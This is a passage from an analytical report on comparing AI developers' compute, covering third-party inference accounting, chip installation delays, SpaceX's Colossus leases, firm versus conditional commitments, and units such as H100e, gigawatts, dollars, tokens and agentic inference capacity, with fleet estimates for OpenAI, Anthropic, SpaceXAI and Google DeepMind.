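Customers can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the developers or from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which runs the models on its own chips. This third-party inference uses compute that could count toward either the developer's total or the cloud company's, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accounted for it differently.

Before 2026, when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, OpenAI booked only its 20 percent share of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI therefore leaves those chips out of OpenAI's fleet and thinks OpenAI's own power figures probably leave them out too. Including them might add up to roughly 25 percent to OpenAI's total. When partners sell Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute, and records the partners' cut as an expense. Its reported compute spending probably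 includes this third-party inference, and Epoch AI doesn't try to remove it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) used an older treatment that would have added about 25 percent to Anthropic's total for these sales. The newer treatment is better because adding compute that Anthropic already pays for would count it twice.

Epoch AI now estimates that third-party inference made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million that year as their share of revenue, and the partners reportedly took half of the gross margin on what they sold. If the margin was between 40 and 80 percent, the partners kept 20 to 40 percent of the revenue, so their sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, near the bottom of that range. Press reports put Anthropic's overall margin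 at 40 percent in 2025, which would place sales at the top. Sales of $1.8 billion would be 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and inference took about 40 percent of its compute spending, so third-party inference would be about 16 percent of its compute.

OpenAI's memo to investors understates Anthropic's compute deficit if its 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic include third-party inference and its 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI do not. The published figures put Anthropic 26 percent behind. Adding 25 percent to OpenAI's total, so that both include third-party inference, widens the gap to 41 percent. Subtracting 10 percent from Anthropic's total, so that neither does, widens it to 34 percent.

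Which rule to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. OpenAI cannot reassign the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models to its own researchers, so they don't belong in a comparison of research compute and are a poor fit for a comparison of total fleets. They do belong in an estimate of how much the world uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales used to be an argument for including them, but OpenAI gave up that share when the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't necessarily control the chips it pays for either, because a cloud partner that has promised Claude to its own customers may not let Anthropic move them to a training run.

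### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's ownership estimates mostly rely on the revenue of chip companies such as Nvidia, which record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler. The chips still have to reach a data center with power, cooling and network connections before anyone can use them.

Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, but says detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late that year. Technical problems can lengthen the delay for the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months, even after cloud companies had received them.

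Such a short delay matters because fleets grow so fast. If a company's stock of chips grows by a factor G each year and installation takes L quarters, the share that is running is

running share = 1 / G^(L/4)

If the total stock of chips sold triples every year, 87 percent of it is running when the delay between sale and operation is half a quarter, 76 percent when the delay is one quarter and 58 percent when it is two. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

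Google's stock of chips more than tripled in 2025, so the delay before new chips start running makes a big difference to its total. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's chips and 74 percent of Meta's were running at the end of the year. The delay barely affects OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals, which start from estimates of the power already in use. It changes only the estimate of which chip generations OpenAI had.

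Assuming the same delay for every chip can give a misleading count of how many are running. Epoch AI acknowledges this with an extreme example in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go straight into use. If a company's stock grew from 1 million chips to 3 million in a year, applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give 1 million running. The actual number would be about 1.7 million, because a third of the 2 million new chips would be running too.

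For SpaceXAI, the difficulty is determining when each stage of a few very large sites came online. Its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, together had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The next stage of Colossus 2 added another 278,000 by April 2026, and Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that any of it was running on December 31. A comparison dated a few months later would show SpaceXAI with about 50% more compute.

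### SpaceX's leases to its rivals

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting part of Colossus to other AI developers. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later amendments raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

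Google agreed in June to lease xAI compute from SpaceX. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that the lease covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, which Epoch AI converts to about 280,000 H100e. Google called the chips "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its agent service for businesses, which customers were using more than it had expected. The chips are therefore inference compute for DeepMind's models.

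A lease between rivals changes the difference in their compute by twice the amount leased. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, its fleet grew by 280,000 H100e and SpaceXAI's shrank by the same amount, so the difference changed by 560,000 H100e. An analyst who adds the leased chips to Anthropic's total without subtracting them from SpaceXAI's counts them twice.

SpaceX hasn't said how many chips Anthropic gets for $3.1 billion a month. At the rate Google pays, that would rent about 940,000 H100e. The same calculation for the original $1.25 billion gives 380,000, which fits Colossus 1 plus part of Colossus 2. The method therefore seems reasonable, though Anthropic may pay a different rate for the later chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the total for both sites to about 2.1 million. After the leases to Anthropic, Google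 and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, SpaceXAI would have about 0.8 million left. Counting by ownership would then give SpaceXAI more than two and a half times the compute it could use.

These leases are also easy to end. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's two agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), so the capacity could go back to SpaceX between April and June. Either side can end Google's lease with 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, Asianet Newsable reports. Musk has defended the short terms by saying "we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts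 circulated online, according to which the company would not extend the arrangement beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

For a comparison dated December 31, 2026, the leased chips belong in Anthropic's total, because neither company can end the agreements before 2027. A forecast for the end of June 2027 should give Anthropic's total with and without them.

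### Firm and conditional commitments

Developers also announce compute they will get years from now. OpenAI, for example, forecasts that its capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. Such promises matter for forecasts, and Anthropic's filing contains unusually detailed information about how firm they are.

A confidential draft in September put Anthropic's planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. By November 10 its total commitments were about $900.9 billion, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The November 2 version, which totals $895.4 billion, has the most useful breakdown. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of that is for arrangements that one side can already terminate or that depend on something that hasn't happened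 yet, such as a supplier finding financing, buildings or regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, appears firm.

The firm share is probably lower, because the $213.8 billion counted as conditional seems to leave out most of the SpaceX money. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, and classes only $4.3 billion of that as conditional or terminable. Yet either company could be out of both SpaceX agreements by July 2027, and the payments from July to September alone would be $9.3 billion at the full rate. Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029. If the $895.4 billion total includes all of that, and none of it is classed as conditional, the firm share could be as low as 63 percent.

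A firm commitment also means only that Anthropic has to pay. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth about $252 billion in the September draft, require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic spends too little with Google, it owes the difference. These terms make Anthropic very likely to use whatever capacity arrives, but suppliers can still deliver late. In its November filing, Anthropic added a warning that some suppliers rely on outside financing, and that without it they might delay, reprice, reduce or fail to deliver the promised capacity.

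Some of the compute promised by smaller suppliers is already in doubt. Lambda, a cloud company, missed a deadline for leasing a facility, so Anthropic may terminate a contract worth $34.9 billion, the industry analyst Nick Patience wrote on November 19. Up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, another cloud company, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. Musk said in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies whose only business was AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX sells competing capacity and has other income.

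Anthropic's larger projects look safer. Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, much of it with conditional support from Broadcom if Anthropic stops paying. It also describes $15.2 billion of data center loans with similar support from Google. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute growth. That is probably right for projects with such guarantors, but it should not be extended to Lambda or Nscale. A forecast of Anthropic's fleet should therefore weight each contract according to who guarantees it, rather than convert the whole $895 billion into chips.

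The table shows how each rule would change a developer's total, starting from the compute it could use at the end of 2025. That figure includes third-party inference for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

| Developer | Count by ownership | Change the rule on third-party inference | Count chips when sold | Apply the 2026 SpaceX leases | Count later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removes nearly everything | Adds up to 25% | Almost no change | No change | Adds 8 GW or more in 2027, on its own forecast |
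| Anthropic | Removes nearly everything | Removes 10%, perhaps 16% | Almost no change | Adds 280,000 H100e for Colossus 1, perhaps 940,000 in all | Adds $895 billion of commitments, of which 63–76% look firm |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly doubles it, by adding the rest of Google's fleet | No estimate | Adds about 45% | Adds about 280,000 H100e | No published figure for the lab |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Nearly doubles it, by adding the recommenders' chips | No estimate | Adds about 35% to the owned part | No change | Adds 600,000 H100e or more from cloud contracts |
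| SpaceXAI | Removes up to 10%, for rented chips | No estimate | Adds up to 278,000 H100e | Removes at least 560,000 H100e | Adds about 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 by early 2027, before leases |

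## In what unit can two developers' compute be compared?

After deciding which chips count as a developer's, an analyst still has to add them up. Developers and analysts have used number of chips, H100e, gigawatts, dollars and tokens as units, and two fleets that are close in one unit can be far apart in another.

### Chip counts and H100-equivalents

The number of chips is easy to announce but a poor measure of compute. At the end of 2025, Amazon's data center campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI counts as 470,000 H100e. Counting chips also misses improvements in them. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because Google was moving to more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

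The H100e corrects for differences in arithmetic speed:

H100e per chip = the chip's peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s

A chip's value in H100 equivalents is its peak rate divided by the H100's, so an H100 counts as 1. Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion FLOP/s and counts as 0.656. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53. A fleet's total is the sum of its chips' values.

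The choice of 8 bits is a compromise, because chips work faster but less precisely when they store each number in fewer bits. Most models are trained in a 16-bit format, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* notes, but developers often run finished models in 8 or 4 bits. A GB200 does 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, twice its 8-bit rate, while an H100 is no faster in 4 bits than in 8. For a model that works well in 4 bits, one GB200 therefore has the arithmetic speed of about five H100s, twice its H100e figure.

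Peak rates can also be "sparse", meaning the chip skips numbers that are zero, or "dense", meaning it skips nothing. Nvidia advertises up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but that is a sparse rate. The H100's 1,979 trillion is a dense rate. Dividing a sparse rate by a dense one would make the newer fleet look larger than it is.

### Gigawatts

OpenAI's memo to investors compared the two companies in gigawatts. To turn power into compute, an analyst has to know or guess which chips use it:

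H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

The IT power per chip is much more than the chip itself draws, because it includes a share of the power used by the rest of the server and by other computing equipment. Epoch AI starts from the power of a common server, which is 1,275 watts per chip for the H100, and adds 14 percent for equipment outside the server, though it considers anything from 0 to 35 percent plausible. On its central figures, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s.

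| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e per chip | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 68,800 | 1.00 | 69,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 47,800 | 2.53 | 121,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 114,800 | 0.656 | 75,000 |

The site with Trainium2 has more than twice as many chips as the site with GB200s, but 38 percent less compute. The two sites would be equal if compared by power.

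Power is a particularly misleading measure of growth over time, because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. OpenAI's capacity rose 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in H100 equivalents rose about 17-fold.

When two developers are compared on the same date, the error from using power as the unit can be small. At the end of 2025, Anthropic relied heavily on Trainium2, but OpenAI still had many older Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI's central estimates give about 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and 890 for OpenAI. The memo's gap of 26 percent in power becomes about 32 percent in H100e. Less than half of that change comes from the chips, and the rest comes from small adjustments that Epoch AI made to the power figures.

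A power figure can also refer to the whole building instead of just the IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a data center draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its IT equipment, so a building that draws 100 megawatts would have 59 to 91 megawatts for that equipment. It gives a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures were for whole buildings.

### Dollars

Spending has the advantage that companies report it and accountants check it. An analyst can convert it with a price:

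H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

A billion dollars a year pays for about 88,000 H100e at $1.30 per H100e-hour, or 114,000 at $1.00. Long-term rentals of Nvidia chips cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, while Epoch AI thinks Google's cost for its own TPUs is probably below $1, because Google designs them and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Google can therefore have more compute than a rival that spends the same amount.

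The price also depends on the chip. Among chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on GB200s bought about 1.8 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s, according to Epoch AI's sales data. The ratio was 4.4 for Trainium2 and 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e. These ratios are based on what buyers paid for the chips, so a developer that rents Trainium2 from Amazon won't necessarily get the whole discount.

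Comparing spending across years also requires adjusting for how much performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. A developer that did most of its buying after that switch got much more performance per dollar than one that bought a year earlier.

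### Tokens served

A count of tokens is weak evidence about a developer's compute, because the number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on the job. Tokens do seem like the natural unit for comparing how well developers can serve their customers, since they measure what a fleet produces.

Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens per second all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. They could produce 20 billion if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips running the same model could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

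A developer that promises fast answers will also serve fewer tokens per chip than one that lets its customers wait. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for a rack of 72 Rubin chips. The rack produced about 800 tokens per second when it handled five requests at once, and about 48,900 when it handled 1,536. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, and the first token arrived within 0.2 seconds nine times out of ten. With 1,536, each user got 32 tokens per second, and the first token arrived within 9.2 seconds nine times out of ten.

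Software also affects how many tokens a fleet can serve. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Two developers with identical fleets could therefore differ twofold in tokens served because only one of them uses it.

Published token counts also combine tokens that take different amounts of compute. Google has claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens per second, which very likely includes input tokens. If users send eight tokens for each one they get back, the models generate only about 130 million per second. Many of those probably come from small models that produce short search summaries, so a rival that served a tenth as many tokens from a much larger model could be using more compute.

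### Why inference depends on memory

H100e measures arithmetic capacity, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, and the rate at which it can do this is its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI models the time for a job as the longer of the arithmetic time and the fetching time, since the chip can do both at once.

When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so it fetches its weights only once and does a lot of arithmetic with them. It writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token it must go through all its weights and read its cache, the stored results of its work on the earlier text. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

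Epoch AI's example is a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form. The rack can fetch 576 terabytes per second from memory, so fetching the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and want 1,000 back. Reading the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of fetching. Writing the answers takes about 920 milliseconds of fetching and at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would hardly speed up the writing.

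Developers reduce the waste by serving more users at once, since one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. They also use the idle arithmetic units to read the next prompts. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack with 8,000-token prompts, but at 130 with 25,000-token prompts, because longer prompts take more arithmetic to read. H100e is therefore a reasonable measure for reading new text, but a poor one for writing or for continuing from text that the model has already read and stored.

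The three 100-megawatt fleets can also be ranked by memory bandwidth and capacity, using the makers' specifications. Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes per second and 80 gigabytes for an H100. A GB200 has 8 terabytes per second and about 186 gigabytes. Amazon lists 46 terabytes per second for a server with 16 Trainium2 chips, or about 2.9 per chip, and 96 gigabytes per chip.

| Chips filling 100 MW | H100e | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
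|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 69,000 | 231,000 TB/s | 5,500 TB |
| GB200 | 121,000 | 383,000 TB/s | 8,900 TB |
| Trainium2 | 75,000 | 330,000 TB/s | 11,000 TB |

Ranking the chips by bandwidth gives the same order as ranking them by H100e, but Trainium2 is only 14 percent behind the GB200 instead of 38 percent. Trainium2 ranks first by memory size, 24 percent ahead of the GB200. Anthropic's large share of Trainium2 is therefore less of a disadvantage for generating text than its H100e total suggests.

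Total memory can also be misleading, because chips that work on one model need fast connections with each other. Nvidia sells Blackwell Ultra, the later version of its Blackwell chip, both in servers that connect eight chips and in racks that connect 72. Nexithon Technologies cites an Epoch AI estimate that each chip in the rack has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of the same chip in a group of eight.

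### Agentic inference capacity

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips to estimate how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the index assumes each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. This is realistic for an agent working on a large piece of software, since it reuses the same long history at each step and adds only a little.

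Memory size matters a lot when so much text is cached. In Epoch AI's Kimi example, the cache takes up 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so 262,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes per user. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Loading the 500 gigabytes of weights leaves 140 gigabytes, enough for 15 users, or about two per chip. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the Blackwell Ultra version of the GB200, has 20,700 gigabytes and room for about 2,200 users, or 31 per chip. By this crude calculation, which ignores speed, one GB300 is equivalent to about 16 H100s. Epoch AI's full model gives a ratio of about 25, while the ratio in H100e is only 2.5.

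The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, so an H200 must have about three times the capacity of an H100, and none of that increase comes from peak arithmetic speed. A Rubin chip has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 on the index, although it has 2.75 times the bandwidth. This is probably in part because both chips have 288 gigabytes of memory.

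Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their combined 8-bit arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 2.6. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth in capacity is 4.2 to 5.1. Capacity grew faster mostly because buyers were shifting to Blackwell chips, which are much better suited to agentic inference. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips had about 73 percent of the world's agentic capacity but only 50 percent of its peak arithmetic speed, so they had about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as all other chips together.

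Growth in total agentic capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total, and the step to Rubin is much smaller than the step from the H200 to the GB300.

The size of the gap between two developers can depend heavily on the index used. If one developer has 100 megawatts of H100s and a rival has 100 megawatts of GB300s, the first developer's gap is about 39 percent in H100e but about 94 percent in agentic inference capacity.

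Such a result should be treated with caution, because the index measures what hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked the index against real runs of the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of the predicted output. The ratios between fleets would stay the same if every chip fell short by the same factor, but software for a new chip is often less mature than software for an old one, so the shortfall may differ between chips.

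Developers can also get around small chip memories by moving cached text that no longer fits to ordinary server memory or disks, as SemiAnalysis describes. Nexithon Technologies recounts a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which an eight-chip server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour once it could keep cached text on fast disks. Without the disks, 60 percent of its reading work went into text it had already processed. WEKA sells storage, and the test used recent chips, so the gain for H100s is unknown. If it is similar or larger, the index exaggerates how far an older fleet is behind.

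Chip makers claim larger gains than the index shows. Nvidia reports that a rack of GB300s supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. Epoch AI's factor of eight per chip is only about five per megawatt, because a GB300 needs more power than an H200. Nvidia's test used shorter requests, with a mean of about 27,000 tokens, and strict speed targets that old chips struggle to meet. Its "up to 20" is also the most favourable case.

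### Utilization

All of these measures describe what chips could do, but the work they do also depends on utilization. If two developers have equal fleets and one reaches 30 percent of the peak rate while the other reaches 20, the first does 50 percent more work. A developer with a third fewer chips than a rival can therefore match it through better engineering. Outsiders rarely know developers' utilization.

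The share of their rated performance that chips reach differs between kinds of work, and it is usually lower for reinforcement learning and experiments than for large pre-training runs. For serving, Epoch AI's fit to real test runs found that chips reached about 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, less than half the share they reached in arithmetic. These losses and a small fixed delay per token reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

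A utilization percentage depends on which peak it refers to. The H100 does 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a training job at 30 percent of that peak runs at 15 percent of the 8-bit peak used to define H100e. Applying the 30 percent to an H100e total would double the estimate of the work done.

Serving wastes compute in another way, because customers don't fill the chips all day. SemiAnalysis uses the term "billable utilization" for the share of serving capacity that handles paid traffic. Busy chips can also answer too slowly, so engineers measure goodput, the number of requests per second that a system completes within its speed targets. As users are added, goodput can peak and fall while total tokens per second keep rising, because more answers arrive too late. For an inference shortage, the relevant capacity is peak goodput.

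### One date or a whole year

A fleet has a size on a particular date, but training a model or serving customers uses compute over time. If a fleet grows at a steady percentage rate, its average size over the year is

average = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

where ln is the natural logarithm. OpenAI's capacity went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so its average was about 1.1 gigawatts, less than 60 percent of the December figure. Anyone who multiplies a year-end fleet by 8,760 hours will overstate what the developer used that year by a wide margin.

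Differences in growth can also change the gap. Suppose two developers each had a million H100e on December 31, but one had doubled its fleet during the year and the other had expanded its fleet sixfold. The first averaged about 720,000 H100e over the year and the second about 465,000. They have no gap at the end of the year, but the second used 35 percent less compute during it.

Anthropic's spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but its power at the end of the year was 74 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet grew nearly sixfold that year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold, so Anthropic was further behind on average than at year-end. If both fleets grew steadily, Anthropic's deficit in H100e was 32 percent at year-end and averaged about 37 percent over the year. Its deficit in spending was 58 percent, so the difference in growth rates explains only a small part of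 the mismatch between spending and power.

Estimating a fleet on one date from yearly spending also requires the spending rate on that date. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to both totals, allowed for faster growth late in 2025, and estimated a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that rate pays for 209,000 H100e. Using the 2024 total instead would give about 146,000.

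Even careful conversions can disagree. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet from both spending and power. The two estimates nearly match for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the estimate from spending is about a third higher. The 2025 match may be partly luck.

### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Suitable unit | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more compute on a given date? | H100e in operation | That all peak rates are dense and 8-bit |
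| Who used more compute for research in a year? | H100e-hours, or spending corrected for price | How fast each fleet grew during the year |
| Which released model took more training? | FLOP in the final run | How much of the run was reinforcement learning |
| Who can serve more agents? | Agentic inference capacity of the chips assigned to inference | How well each developer's software uses its chips |
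| Whose customers use more? | Tokens written, separately for each model | Length of requests and promised speed |
| Who has more room for new chips? | Gigawatts of IT power | Whether the figure includes cooling |
| Who is paying more? | Dollars | Contract length and who owns the chips |

Total compute is the hardest to put in one unit, because some of a fleet's work depends on arithmetic and some on memory. H100e is the best default. Research takes about half or more of the leading developers' compute, and the pre-training part of it depends heavily on arithmetic speed, because pre-training processes whole passages at once, much as a model reads a prompt. Agentic inference capacity would greatly exaggerate the pre-training advantage of a developer with the newest chips. The case for H100e weakens as developers shift research toward reinforcement learning, because models then write large amounts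 of text, and that depends more on memory.

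## How large are the gaps, and how sure can an outsider be?

No large American developer publishes a full count of the chips it uses. OpenAI comes closest, because it has disclosed its fleet's power capacity at the end of three successive years. For the other four, Epoch AI had to start from other evidence, and its September 2026 estimates range from fairly solid to little better than informed guesses.

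Each estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, such as a fleet's power and the H100e that a megawatt supports. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI sets a range of plausible values for each number. A program then picks a random value from each range, calculates the fleet's size, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. This is a good way to combine uncertainties if the ranges are right. Where a range is a guess, the interval only reflects how unsure Epoch AI felt about it.

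### OpenAI and Anthropic: estimates from power

According to ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт*, a Russian trade report, OpenAI disclosed its capacity figures in January 2026 alongside its annualised revenue, which had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $20 billion in 2025, and argued that its investment in data centers followed demand. The 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 was an estimate, since the year had just ended.

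Epoch AI starts from 1,900 megawatts and allows for 50 megawatts of rounding in either direction, errors in OpenAI's own count, and a small chance that the figure includes cooling. The central estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291. Epoch AI then assumes that all of this power runs Nvidia chips, in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them a few months before each year's expansion. This is a reasonable way to guess the mix because OpenAI used few other chips in 2025 and its long contracts keep older chips in the fleet. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

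If the 1.9 gigawatts did include cooling, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI treats this surprisingly low result as a reason to doubt that reading. By itself that is a weak reason, because an unexpected result doesn't justify rejecting an input.

OpenAI's spending is better evidence. Its reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025, imply a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025 if spending grew steadily. Epoch AI estimated from these bills that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), only 6 percent below the estimate from power. If it had little more than 1 million, OpenAI would have been paying around $2.60 per H100e-hour, at least a dollar more than long-term rentals of Nvidia chips cost that summer.

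The two estimates agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate is 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) and the power estimate is 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and converting yearly bills into H100e requires more assumptions. That seems right, but there is still some doubt about how fast OpenAI grew, since its fleet expanded about 4.5-fold in 2025 based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending.

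Anthropic had disclosed nothing comparable, so Epoch AI started from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo (range 1.0 to 1.9). Nvidia's and Google's chips do a similar amount of computing per megawatt, so the calculation needs only two groups:

fleet = IT power × (t × 754 + (1 − t) × 977)

Here t is the share of the power that goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply about 754 H100e per megawatt, against 977 for the rest. Epoch AI estimates that t is 52 percent, with a range of 35 to 70 percent. After small adjustments, the fleet averages 865 H100e per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million H100e (0.84 to 1.72 million).

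The value of t is a guess based on the size of Amazon's data centers, but raising it from 20 to 80 percent lowers the total by only 15 percent, from 1.30 million to 1.11 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power figure.

Some evidence about Anthropic's compute doesn't depend on OpenAI. Amazon built its Indiana campus, with 470,000 H100e, for Anthropic, which probably also used most or all of a Mississippi campus with about 200,000. Epoch AI concludes that the two campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, before counting the many Nvidia and Google chips it rented. Amazon also disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts was Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58 percent of those chips, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer. These checks make a fleet much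 below 800,000 H100e hard to believe, but they do little to narrow the upper end of the range.

### SpaceXAI: estimates from sites and filings

SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, because it kept most of its chips in two places and its parent has described both to investors. The 554,000 H100e at Colossus at the end of 2025 came from 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell chips at the first site, and 110,000 GB200s at the second. SpaceX's filings don't give the next stage's opening date, so Epoch AI used its satellite-based model of the site, which still had Colossus 2 at its original size in January 2026.

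xAI's rented compute is harder to estimate. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle in 2024 and may have kept renting them. SpaceX's prospectus combines cloud rental with other infrastructure costs, and Epoch AI infers from the increase in that combined figure that cloud spending was perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion in 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for the whole year.

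Epoch AI has published two totals for SpaceXAI: 615,000 H100e in the announcement of the estimates (interval 551,000 to 700,000) and 635,000 in the documentation (interval 587,000 to 787,000). The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

### Google DeepMind and Meta: estimates from the parent company

For the labs inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the parent company's chips and estimates the lab's share. By its estimate, Google owned 3.73 million H100e in TPUs and 1.23 million in Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Allowing for chips that weren't yet running reduces the total to 3.42 million. Multiplying by DeepMind's estimated share of 46 percent gives 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

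Better data on Google's chips alone wouldn't help much, because most of the width of that interval comes from DeepMind's share.

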